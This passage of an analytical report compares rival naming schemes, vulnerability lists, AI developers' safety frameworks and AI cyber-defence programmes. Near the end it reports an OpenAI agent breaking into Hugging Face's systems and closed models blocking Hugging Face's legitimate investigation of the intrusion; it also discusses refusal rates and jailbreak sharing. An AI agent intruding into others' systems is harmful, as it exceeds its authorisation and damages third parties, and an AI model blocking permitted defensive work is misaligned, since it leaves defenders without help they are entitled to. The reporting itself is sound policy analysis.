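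Roa and colleagues, who work at a Spanish university and have no commercial stake in a naming scheme, largely support this defence. They cite Winnti, a malicious program in use since 2010. Analysts at first attributed every break-in that involved it to one "Winnti Group", and only later found that several groups were using it. Roa and colleagues add that two companies might group the same break-ins differently even if both could see all the evidence, which they usually can't. They think a universal standard is possible in theory but would be very hard to adopt unless companies first found a way to share sensitive data about their customers.

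This explains why two companies may be unable to tell whether their groups match, but not why they keep separate names after establishing that they do. They may want to keep the credit, or to avoid the work of relabelling years of reports and products.

### Translating names instead of replacing them

On 2 June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that their analysts had matched the two companies' names for more than 80 threat groups. CrowdStrike (2025) called the result a "Rosetta Stone" that linked the names without imposing a standard. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* likewise said the project was not meant to create a single standard, and added that Google's Mandiant unit and Palo Alto Networks would contribute. CIO Dive reported that Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, said each company would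 keep its own methods, data and names.

Tables of aliases had existed for years, but outsiders had compiled many of them by comparing published reports. This time the companies' own analysts compared their findings directly, which should make the matches more reliable. Microsoft (2026) was still publishing an updated list the following March.

The worked example from the economics of standards helps to explain why companies would like this arrangement. In that example, each developer got 9 points from separate standards and 11 from a neutral forum's standard. Suppose a translation table restores 3 of the 4 points of compatibility that separate standards lose, and costs each developer 0.5 points to maintain. Each developer then gets 9 + 3 − 0.5 = 11.5 points, more than the forum's 11. Companies will prefer translation to the forum whenever it restores more than 2 points after costs, even if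 their customers would rather not look anything up.

Translation works best when the names refer to the same thing. Mann and Christey noticed in 1999 that two entries may be equal, one may include the other, or they may merely overlap. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but if the entries only overlap, A and C may share different parts of B and have nothing in common with each other. Lists that treat every overlap as an alias can therefore produce clusters like the one with 520 names.

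A table matching two companies' threat names also does little for customers of a third. Roa and colleagues found 17 vendor naming systems, counting Microsoft's old and new ones separately. Matching every pair would take 136 tables, while matching each system to a common list would take 17. The Microsoft and CrowdStrike table could grow into such a list, but the two companies planned to lead the working group that maintains it, so the group isn't a neutral forum.

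Easterly and Martin welcomed the table but wanted governments to promote one public, neutral naming system. They disputed that this was impractical, noting that NATO has standard names for foreign aircraft and doctors have standard codes for diseases. These examples only partly support their case, because there is usually more public evidence about an aircraft or a disease than about a hacking group.

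In July 2026 Google introduced another set of names. APT29 became Ice Relic, and "Relic" now marks every Russian group. The new scheme replaced two older ones within the company, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). One came from Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, and the other from Google's own Threat Analysis Group. Google chose its own words for the new names, but CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* noted that they follow the same basic structure as CrowdStrike's, with one word for the group and another for its country or motive.

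The change appeared to sideline the 2025 project, according to a report summarised in SC Media's *Google introduces new cybercrime naming taxonomy, diverging from Microsoft's initiative*. That is only partly fair, because the project had never asked anyone to give up a naming system, and Google continued to list other vendors' aliases in its own product. But whenever a company renames the groups it tracks, everyone else has to update their tables, as they did in April 2023, when Microsoft replaced names based on chemical elements, trees and volcanoes with names based on the weather.

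### A neutral list with one funder

CVE avoided these disputes because no vendor controlled it, but it depended on US government funding. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the list was about to end, according to Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*.

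Three alternatives drew attention that spring. Members of CVE's board announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that they hoped would take over the programme and end its dependence on one government. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg launched GCVE, a system in which organisations can assign numbers to flaws without a central authority. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened a public database of flaws in May.

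Before the funding scare, an EU law passed in 2022 had already required the European database, and the board members had been planning their foundation for about a year. The scare made the case for both projects much stronger.

None of the three caused fragmentation at first. The foundation wanted to run the existing list. The EU database shows CVE numbers next to its own, and GCVE reserves a block of its numbers for existing CVE entries, so users can match entries across the systems. Fragmentation would begin if many flaws had a number in one system but never appeared in the others. Companies might then have to search several lists, even though no vendor had tried to take credit for any of them.

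CISA later said it would continue to fund MITRE after the 11 months, but even CVE's board could not see the contract's terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. The board could therefore oversee the list without knowing how secure its funding was.

In late 2026 CVE was still the main list, and the foundation had not taken it over. According to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, more than 67,000 new entries had appeared by mid-September, partly because AI was finding flaws faster. That month CISA published a plan, without deadlines, to improve the records and the programme's governance. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline measurements needed to judge progress.

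Some members of Congress wanted to make the CVE programme more secure by using the annual defence bill to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for CVE to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law could make another sudden lapse less likely, but it would also tie a list used worldwide more closely to one government.

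## AI developers' separate frameworks and first joint bodies, 2023 to early 2026

AI developers' first safety frameworks had different names but shared one idea. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. For example, a developer could test each new model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise to release any model that has this ability only with filters that block such help. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is dated 17 May 2024 in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety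 Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

Anthropic hoped that others would follow its lead. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls for rules that are "exportable" and describes its own as an example that other companies might draw on. Other companies did draw on them, but gave their own versions different titles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with new laws, credits METR with the original proposal and does not mention Anthropic. The credit to METR is accurate, and it also spares OpenAI from naming its main rival as the source. The different titles are weak evidence that the companies were competing for credit, because a set of rules that binds only one company may need its own title anyway.

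### What a checklist can compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the broadest comparison, checks twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting development. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight give conditions for halting development.

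The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contain all nine elements on METR's checklist, but the checklist doesn't measure how demanding each element is. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially and prints excerpts to show how. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since METR made the comparison.

Following one risk through the current versions of the frameworks is a better test. Advanced cyber capability is a good choice because all three companies sell models that can find flaws in software.

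### One risk in three frameworks

Each framework has to specify what triggers stronger safeguards, how well the company must then protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and who decides. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's filters or monitoring.

RAND, a US research institute, published a scale for protecting weights in 2024. It has five security levels, which depend on the attackers a company could probably stop:

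| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The next table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For Google DeepMind's trigger, the table uses the wording in force in January 2026, as quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

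| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No cyber threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
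| Protection of weights | Existing protections, which other abilities trigger | High: a list of security controls. Critical: halt development until the company has set a standard | "Security Level 2+", or whatever the company judges adequate |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |

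Suppose a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary business software by itself, but fails against well-defended systems. OpenAI would probably rate it High, because it automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much more harm attackers could do with the model, which could put it above or below the company's threshold. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for this capability.

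Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without fixed safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum included that entry in a table of its members' cyber thresholds on 13 February 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy eleven days later and left the entry out. Its separate framework for complying with California law does cover cyberattacks, but only two of the three companies' best-known documents contain a cyber threshold.

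The labels are also misleading. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and defines them as the points where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI calls a similar level "High" and keeps "Critical" for abilities that create an unprecedented kind of threat. A model that is "critical" at Google DeepMind might therefore be only "high" at OpenAI, much as a "critical" flaw in Firefox might get a lower rating in Chromium.

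### Where RAND's levels help

RAND's scale should avoid this problem, because it describes attackers and belongs to none of the developers. Google DeepMind uses it most directly, but has modified it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) began to recommend a security level for each of its thresholds. Version 3.1 raised the level for misuse risks, which include cyberattacks, to 2+. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, 2+ is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND deals with such attackers at level 3, so Google DeepMind's standard presumably falls between levels 2 and 3.

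Anthropic mentions only RAND's level 4, and only as a recommendation for the whole industry. The recommendation covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or automate most AI research. For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced at a lower threshold, for models that could help with known chemical and biological weapons. Those protections make the weights harder to steal for any purpose, including cyberattacks, but the policy doesn't assign them a RAND level.

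OpenAI does not use RAND's scale. Its framework lists controls such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and outside audits, and aligns them with general security standards such as ISO 27001. An expert with access to OpenAI's systems could probably assign a RAND level to these controls, but a reader of the framework can't, because the list doesn't show how well they work together or which attackers they would stop.

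As the last row of the table shows, company insiders make the decision in all three cases. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, normally learn of a decision after the chief executive has made it, but they must approve it if it depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave the task to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council.

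On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached one of these thresholds, Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. It continued smaller training runs and resumed some Astra work under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra*.

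The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. But the framework called for halting development until the company had set a security standard for Critical models, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a partial pause before the rating was final met that rule. Outsiders also couldn't look up whether a Claude model had crossed the same threshold, because Anthropic didn't have one.

### Rules that depend on rivals' safeguards

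Comparability matters to developers as well as outsiders, because all three frameworks tie some of a company's safeguards to its competitors' safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as its own safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind may accept a lower security level if other developers apply that level to similar models. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction once it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case that those models are safe.

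Each of these rules requires a company to judge how well its competitors protect their models. If the frameworks don't show how well, a company may wrongly conclude that a competitor is careless and lower its own standards. In Varian's weakest-link case, that would reduce everyone's security. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

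Anthropic's February 2026 revision made the frameworks harder to compare in one respect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined "AI Safety Levels" with specific safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. For future models, the new policy mostly asks a developer to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Such arguments can't be compared line by line as lists of safeguards can, so someone has to judge them. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid, but it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

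Under the revision, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions. Because such reports describe the safeguards a company actually uses, they could eventually allow better comparisons between developers than the frameworks do, but only if other developers published similar reports and the same reviewers could examine them. Anthropic says that third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments, an idea that came up again later in 2026 in the debate over a proposed authority called SAFA.

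### What the law has made common

Governments have required developers to have frameworks but have not made the frameworks uniform. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Writing an early framework therefore gave companies influence over the rules, as the economics of standards would suggest, although several companies and METR share the credit. A passage of California's law quoted by METR requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law lets developers choose those thresholds.

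Legal definitions can also add another version of the same measure. OpenAI's own framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its document for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That document divides cyber risk into three tiers. The top tier repeats the framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, and the middle tier resembles the framework's High level but adds that the model must give substantial help to "small organizations". Regulators and the public could therefore read slightly different accounts of the same model from the same company.

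### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, two months before the first framework appeared. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The members fund the Forum and supply its board, so the industry controls it but no single company does. In January 2026 it had six members, and some important developers, including xAI, did not belong.

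The Frontier Model Forum has published a series of reports on how to implement safety frameworks. In its February 2026 cyber report, it found that members' thresholds were variations on two ideas, that a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it could carry out a whole attack by itself. The Forum called this an emerging consensus but conceded that nobody had defined "significant", which made it difficult to compare companies reliably. Members also differed on which attackers to consider. Amazon's threshold refers to an attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while Microsoft's highest level covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts.

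The developers did not use the same tests either. The report gives what it calls an incomplete list of nine public benchmarks that members had cited in their own publications. Only SWE-bench Verified is listed for all three of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it tests whether a model can fix ordinary bugs in open-source software. OpenAI cited CVE-Bench for attacks on known flaws, and Anthropic cited CyberGym. Even the same test may give different results, because developers give their models different hacking tools and instructions. The Frontier Model Forum says this lack of standardisation makes results hard to compare.

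The Forum made more practical progress on sharing information. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models. If one company discovers a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models, it can warn them before criminals learn of it. Gordon and colleagues' model shows why sharing may need a formal agreement, since each company would rather receive such warnings than provide them. The members share privately, so outsiders can't tell how much they share or how often sharing prevents harm.

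Sharing warnings is easier than agreeing on thresholds, because a warning is useful even if the recipient rates the problem differently, and no company has to give up a framework that bears its name. The Forum turned to common ratings later, when it proposed the jailbreak scale in 2026.

### Google's framework and the Coalition for Secure AI

Google worked with other companies on the everyday security of AI systems, such as protecting training data and blocking prompt injection. It published its own Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023, and in July 2024 it helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, whose other founding sponsors included Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cisco. The coalition operates under OASIS Open, an established standards organisation. Sponsors sit on its governing board, and anyone can contribute to its technical work.

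In 2025 Google gave the coalition the data behind SAIF's risk map, which matches common risks to the controls that reduce them, so other companies could edit and extend the map under the coalition's name. The coalition has also published principles for securing AI agents, guidance on responding to attacks on AI systems, and a method for signing models so that users can check whether anyone has altered them.

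This is the clearest early case of an AI developer giving its work to a neutral forum. Google may have had little to lose, because it sells cloud computing and benefits when customers feel safe using AI. It also kept some of the credit by continuing to develop SAIF under its own name, much as the card brands kept their own compliance programmes. Cisco, another member of the forum, still published its own framework in 2025.

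### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 came closer to a direct comparison than any framework had. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company used its own tests, relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, and wrote its own report. No joint body controlled the exercise or set a common pass mark.

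A pass mark would have been hard to choose. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, for example, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. Which company did better depends on how many unanswered questions a user would accept to avoid one false answer. Because both companies' models faced the same questions, readers could see this trade-off and decide for themselves, which they can't do with the frameworks.

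### Useful experiments or incomparable claims?

Developers did improve their frameworks by imitating one another. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for deciding which risks to track. Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Forum among the sources that informed its framework. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for some risks so that it could act before a model reached the main ones, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI already had two levels, although there is no evidence that Google DeepMind copied them.

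Companies also learned from their own mistakes. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. A common standard in 2023 might have bound every company to the three-month interval. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it said that two years of experience had revealed benefits and shortcomings.

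Companies have mostly copied each other's procedures, such as which reports to write and who should receive them, which are easy to judge by reading or trying them. Thresholds are harder to judge. Nobody can tell whether Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is better than OpenAI's without applying both to the same models. Each company has tried its own thresholds, but they haven't collected the results in a form that would show which ones worked.

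For thresholds, the less favourable reading, that the frameworks are claims outsiders cannot compare, therefore fits better. The claims may still be true, and the companies may not have wanted to prevent comparison. OpenAI might avoid stating a RAND level because it doesn't want to help attackers, because the level is hard to verify, or because a precise promise could create legal trouble. Any of these reasons would hinder comparison as much as a wish to keep its framework distinct.

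The developers could fix much of this without merging their frameworks. Each could keep its own name and thresholds but publish results from a common set of cyber tests, run with the same tools, and have an outside assessor state which RAND level its security meets. The companies would lose little credit by doing this, as with adding CVE numbers to a vendor's own database, but it could reveal that one developer rates a result "high" when another rates the same result "acceptable".

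## Rival AI programmes for finding software flaws, April to August 2026

By 2026, frontier developers were offering businesses AI models with cyber abilities that the developers' own safety frameworks treated as dangerous. A request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by giving selected defenders more access than the public, but each ran its own programme.

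### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started first, on 5 February. It said in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that automatic filters might interrupt security work done with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, but that people who proved their identity would face less interruption. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for using its models to teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

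On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Eleven launch partners would use the model in their defensive work. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It later drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Glasswing partners.

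A week later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days later, lists 17 companies that had signed up. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners, so joining one programme did not rule out joining the other.

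Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less accommodating. In *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory, he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. The remark is good evidence that he saw Glasswing partly as a bid for customers and attention. It doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings were insincere, or that OpenAI built its own programme to win back attention.

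OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May. The programme combined OpenAI's models with Codex Security, the company's tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, and with partners' products (The Hacker News, 2026). IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* called the programme OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Gizmodo's *‘Daybreak’* pointed out that the announcement never used the word "project", and suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to discourage comparisons with Project Glasswing.

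These are reporters' inferences, and the dates only partly support them, because most of Daybreak's parts already existed. Codex Security had been in private testing since about October 2025, and OpenAI had published its rules for reporting flaws a month before that.

### Whether Anthropic invited OpenAI

In its launch announcement, Anthropic invited "other AI industry members" to help set standards for the industry, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. The announcement does not name OpenAI, though OpenAI could have read it as an invitation. Neither company's public statements about these programmes mention a specific offer or a refusal.

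On 9 April, two days after Glasswing's launch, the journalist Alex Heath asked Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, whether OpenAI could take part. According to DigitalToday's summary of the interview, Graham said he would welcome it "in principle", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind should join whatever Glasswing became. It is unclear from his answer whether Anthropic approached OpenAI before the launch.

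Graham also described terms that OpenAI might have found hard to accept. Participants could use Mythos only for security work, not for research or product development, while Anthropic could use it as it liked. He acknowledged the imbalance but called it normal for a company with its own research. The restriction matters little to a bank, but OpenAI would have been promoting a competitor's model while its own security models went unused. Its position resembles that of the rival in the worked example who does better by staying out.

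### Who got access

The programmes differed most in how they chose their users.

| | Anthropic's Glasswing | OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 50 organisations in April; about 150 more from June | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams from April; 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September |
| Selection | Anthropic chose organisations that maintain widely used or critical systems | Anyone could apply, and OpenAI checked identity and other signs of trustworthiness |
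| Strictest checks | The June group had to meet Anthropic's security requirements | OpenAI limited its most permissive models to vetted organisations and researchers |
| Model | Mythos Preview | Existing models with fewer refusals; specialised cyber models for the highest tiers |
| Some launch partners | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft | Akamai, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Oracle, Zscaler |

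OpenAI defended its method by arguing that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic argued for a short list on the grounds that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

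Both positions had drawbacks. IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door* noted that none of the first 50 or so Glasswing partners was from Australia or New Zealand. But the programmes' sizes are a poor measure of their openness, because most of OpenAI's users got a less restricted version of an existing model, while all of Anthropic's got a model that the public could not use. OpenAI was also selective about who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was closer to Anthropic's model.

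The two methods later became more alike. By September OpenAI had divided Daybreak into Blue, for common defensive work, and Red, for more sensitive work with specialised models. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security teams could apply for, and began moving Glasswing's members into one of them. But a security company that wants both developers' models still has to satisfy two sets of checks. The card brands solved a similar problem by recognising the same inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same without sharing their models or giving up their programmes' names.

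### Two sets of rules for reporting flaws

The maintainer of a popular open-source project may receive reports from both companies without choosing to join either programme, and each company follows its own policy.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publication. OpenAI usually waits for the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer does not respond. Anthropic has used a 90-day deadline. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. If a fix is released sooner, the deadline is the date of its release. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days.

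Suppose both companies report the same serious flaw to a volunteer maintainer on 1 February 2027. Under Anthropic's policy, details could become public around 3 March, or 17 March with an extension. OpenAI might be willing to wait until May, but that would not help, because the flaw would already be public. When policies differ, the maintainer usually has only until the earlier deadline. If the companies instead report two different flaws, the maintainer has a reason to fix the one from Anthropic first, even if the one from OpenAI is more dangerous.

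Both policies are defensible. A deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who might otherwise ignore a report, and a shorter one makes sense if attackers' models can soon find the same flaw. Flexibility helps a volunteer who gets too many reports to fix every flaw on schedule. Anthropic also promises to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, but that agreement doesn't limit what the other company sends.

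The policies also let the companies claim credit for their findings. OpenAI asks for its discoveries to be credited to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark". Anthropic gives each finding its own number, beginning with "ANT", and lists the CVE number beside it once one is public. Much the same compromise let security vendors adopt CVE while keeping their own databases.

Even here, the two numbers do not always match one to one. In the November version of its public ledger, Anthropic (2026) lists at least four ANT numbers that each correspond to two CVE numbers. One of them, for the FreeBSD operating system, seems to cover two flaws that an attacker could use together. Counting Anthropic's discoveries by ANT number therefore gives a different total from counting them by CVE entry.

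The ledger also lets Anthropic show that it knew about a flaw without revealing the flaw. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Changing even one word of the details would change the code, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This could help settle who found a flaw first. It is weaker evidence of the exact date, because Anthropic takes the listed dates from its own records, and some are earlier than when the hash first appeared.

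### What the programmes found and fixed

Both programmes found flaws faster than people could repair them. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

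Open-source projects had a harder time. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them. Coopersmith (2026) copied these figures from Anthropic's dashboard to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Part of that criticism was premature, because many of the reports were only weeks old and publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. He had a stronger case for wanting evidence that outsiders could check. The security firm VulnCheck later found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws when its ledger showed only 202.

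By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits look for flaws in open-source software and write fixes. That autumn, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 858 findings and 263 patches from work on 41 projects. Maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches.

OpenAI's rate of 17% (143 of 858) is higher than Anthropic's, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI counts findings that still need validation, whereas Anthropic counts reports it has sent. Anthropic's rate would be under 2% if it counted all 37,966 possible flaws that its models had flagged, and OpenAI's would be 54% if it counted only the patches it had written. Reports also differ in quality. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside firm's check, in some cases because maintainers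 had asked for unfiltered findings. OpenAI's figures come from a much smaller project that develops and tests fixes before maintainers review them.

The companies could make these figures comparable by agreeing on a few definitions, such as when a finding counts as confirmed and when a flaw counts as fixed. Neither would have to change how it searches for flaws. Without shared definitions, each company can publish accurate figures that make it appear to be ahead.

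### Open models and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with closed models, which run only on their developers' systems. The models blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download and run, on its own machines. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contain the break-in.

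This account comes from *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA's announcement of a group it launched on 27 July to develop open tools for AI security. NVIDIA does not mention OpenAI's part in the incident, but Tom's Hardware does in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*.

NVIDIA argues that defenders can inspect and adapt open models and keep sensitive data on their own computers, and that no supplier can cut them off during an attack. It accepts that criminals can misuse open models or remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models also carry risks and that defenders need both kinds.

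The Hugging Face incident partly supports this argument by showing that general safeguards can block a legitimate defender when time is short. A verified-access programme might have avoided the problem, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack and the programme's filters had recognised the work as legitimate. Hugging Face might also have had to rely on the company whose agent was responsible for the attack, a dependence that an open model removes.

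Misuse can be worse with open models even if it also happens with closed ones. Anthropic or OpenAI can close a criminal's account, but nobody can recall weights that the criminal has already downloaded. We can't use one incident in which an open model helped a defender to estimate how often such models help attackers.

The companies making this argument also stand to gain from it. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits if many organisations run models on their own hardware. Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of them. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they mean that neither side is a neutral judge of how much openness security requires.

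### Who joined the Alliance

Reports of the Alliance's size differ partly because it grew quickly. At its launch on 27 July, Tom's Hardware reported more than 30 members and Callahan reported 37 (*Nvidia’s Open Secure AI Alliance Has 37 Members*). A 25 October copy of NVIDIA's announcement lists 122 "inaugural partners", although most had joined after the launch.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were not among them. Callahan wrote that the four had declined to join, but NVIDIA's announcement doesn't show whether it had asked them. Their absence also reveals little about their views on open models. Meta had signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models on 24 July, and Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI therefore publicly backed open-weight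 models within days of reports that it was warning officials about the most powerful ones. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to releasing certain models, but they make it hard to divide the industry into open and closed camps.

Many companies still joined programmes on both sides. Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks appear on Glasswing's launch list, OpenAI's April list and the Alliance's list. Microsoft belonged to both Glasswing and the Alliance. On the day the Alliance launched, Microsoft also announced another alliance, EXTRA, in which outsiders would test AI systems by attacking them.

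The proposed SAFE guidelines for sharing findings from security incidents address a need shared by open and closed developers. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim knows what the agent did on its systems, while the agent's developer knows what instructions and tools the agent had. Other companies need both accounts to learn how to prevent similar break-ins. If every alliance asked for this information in a different form, or shared it only with members, some companies would see only one.

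### Eighteen initiatives, and two with the same name

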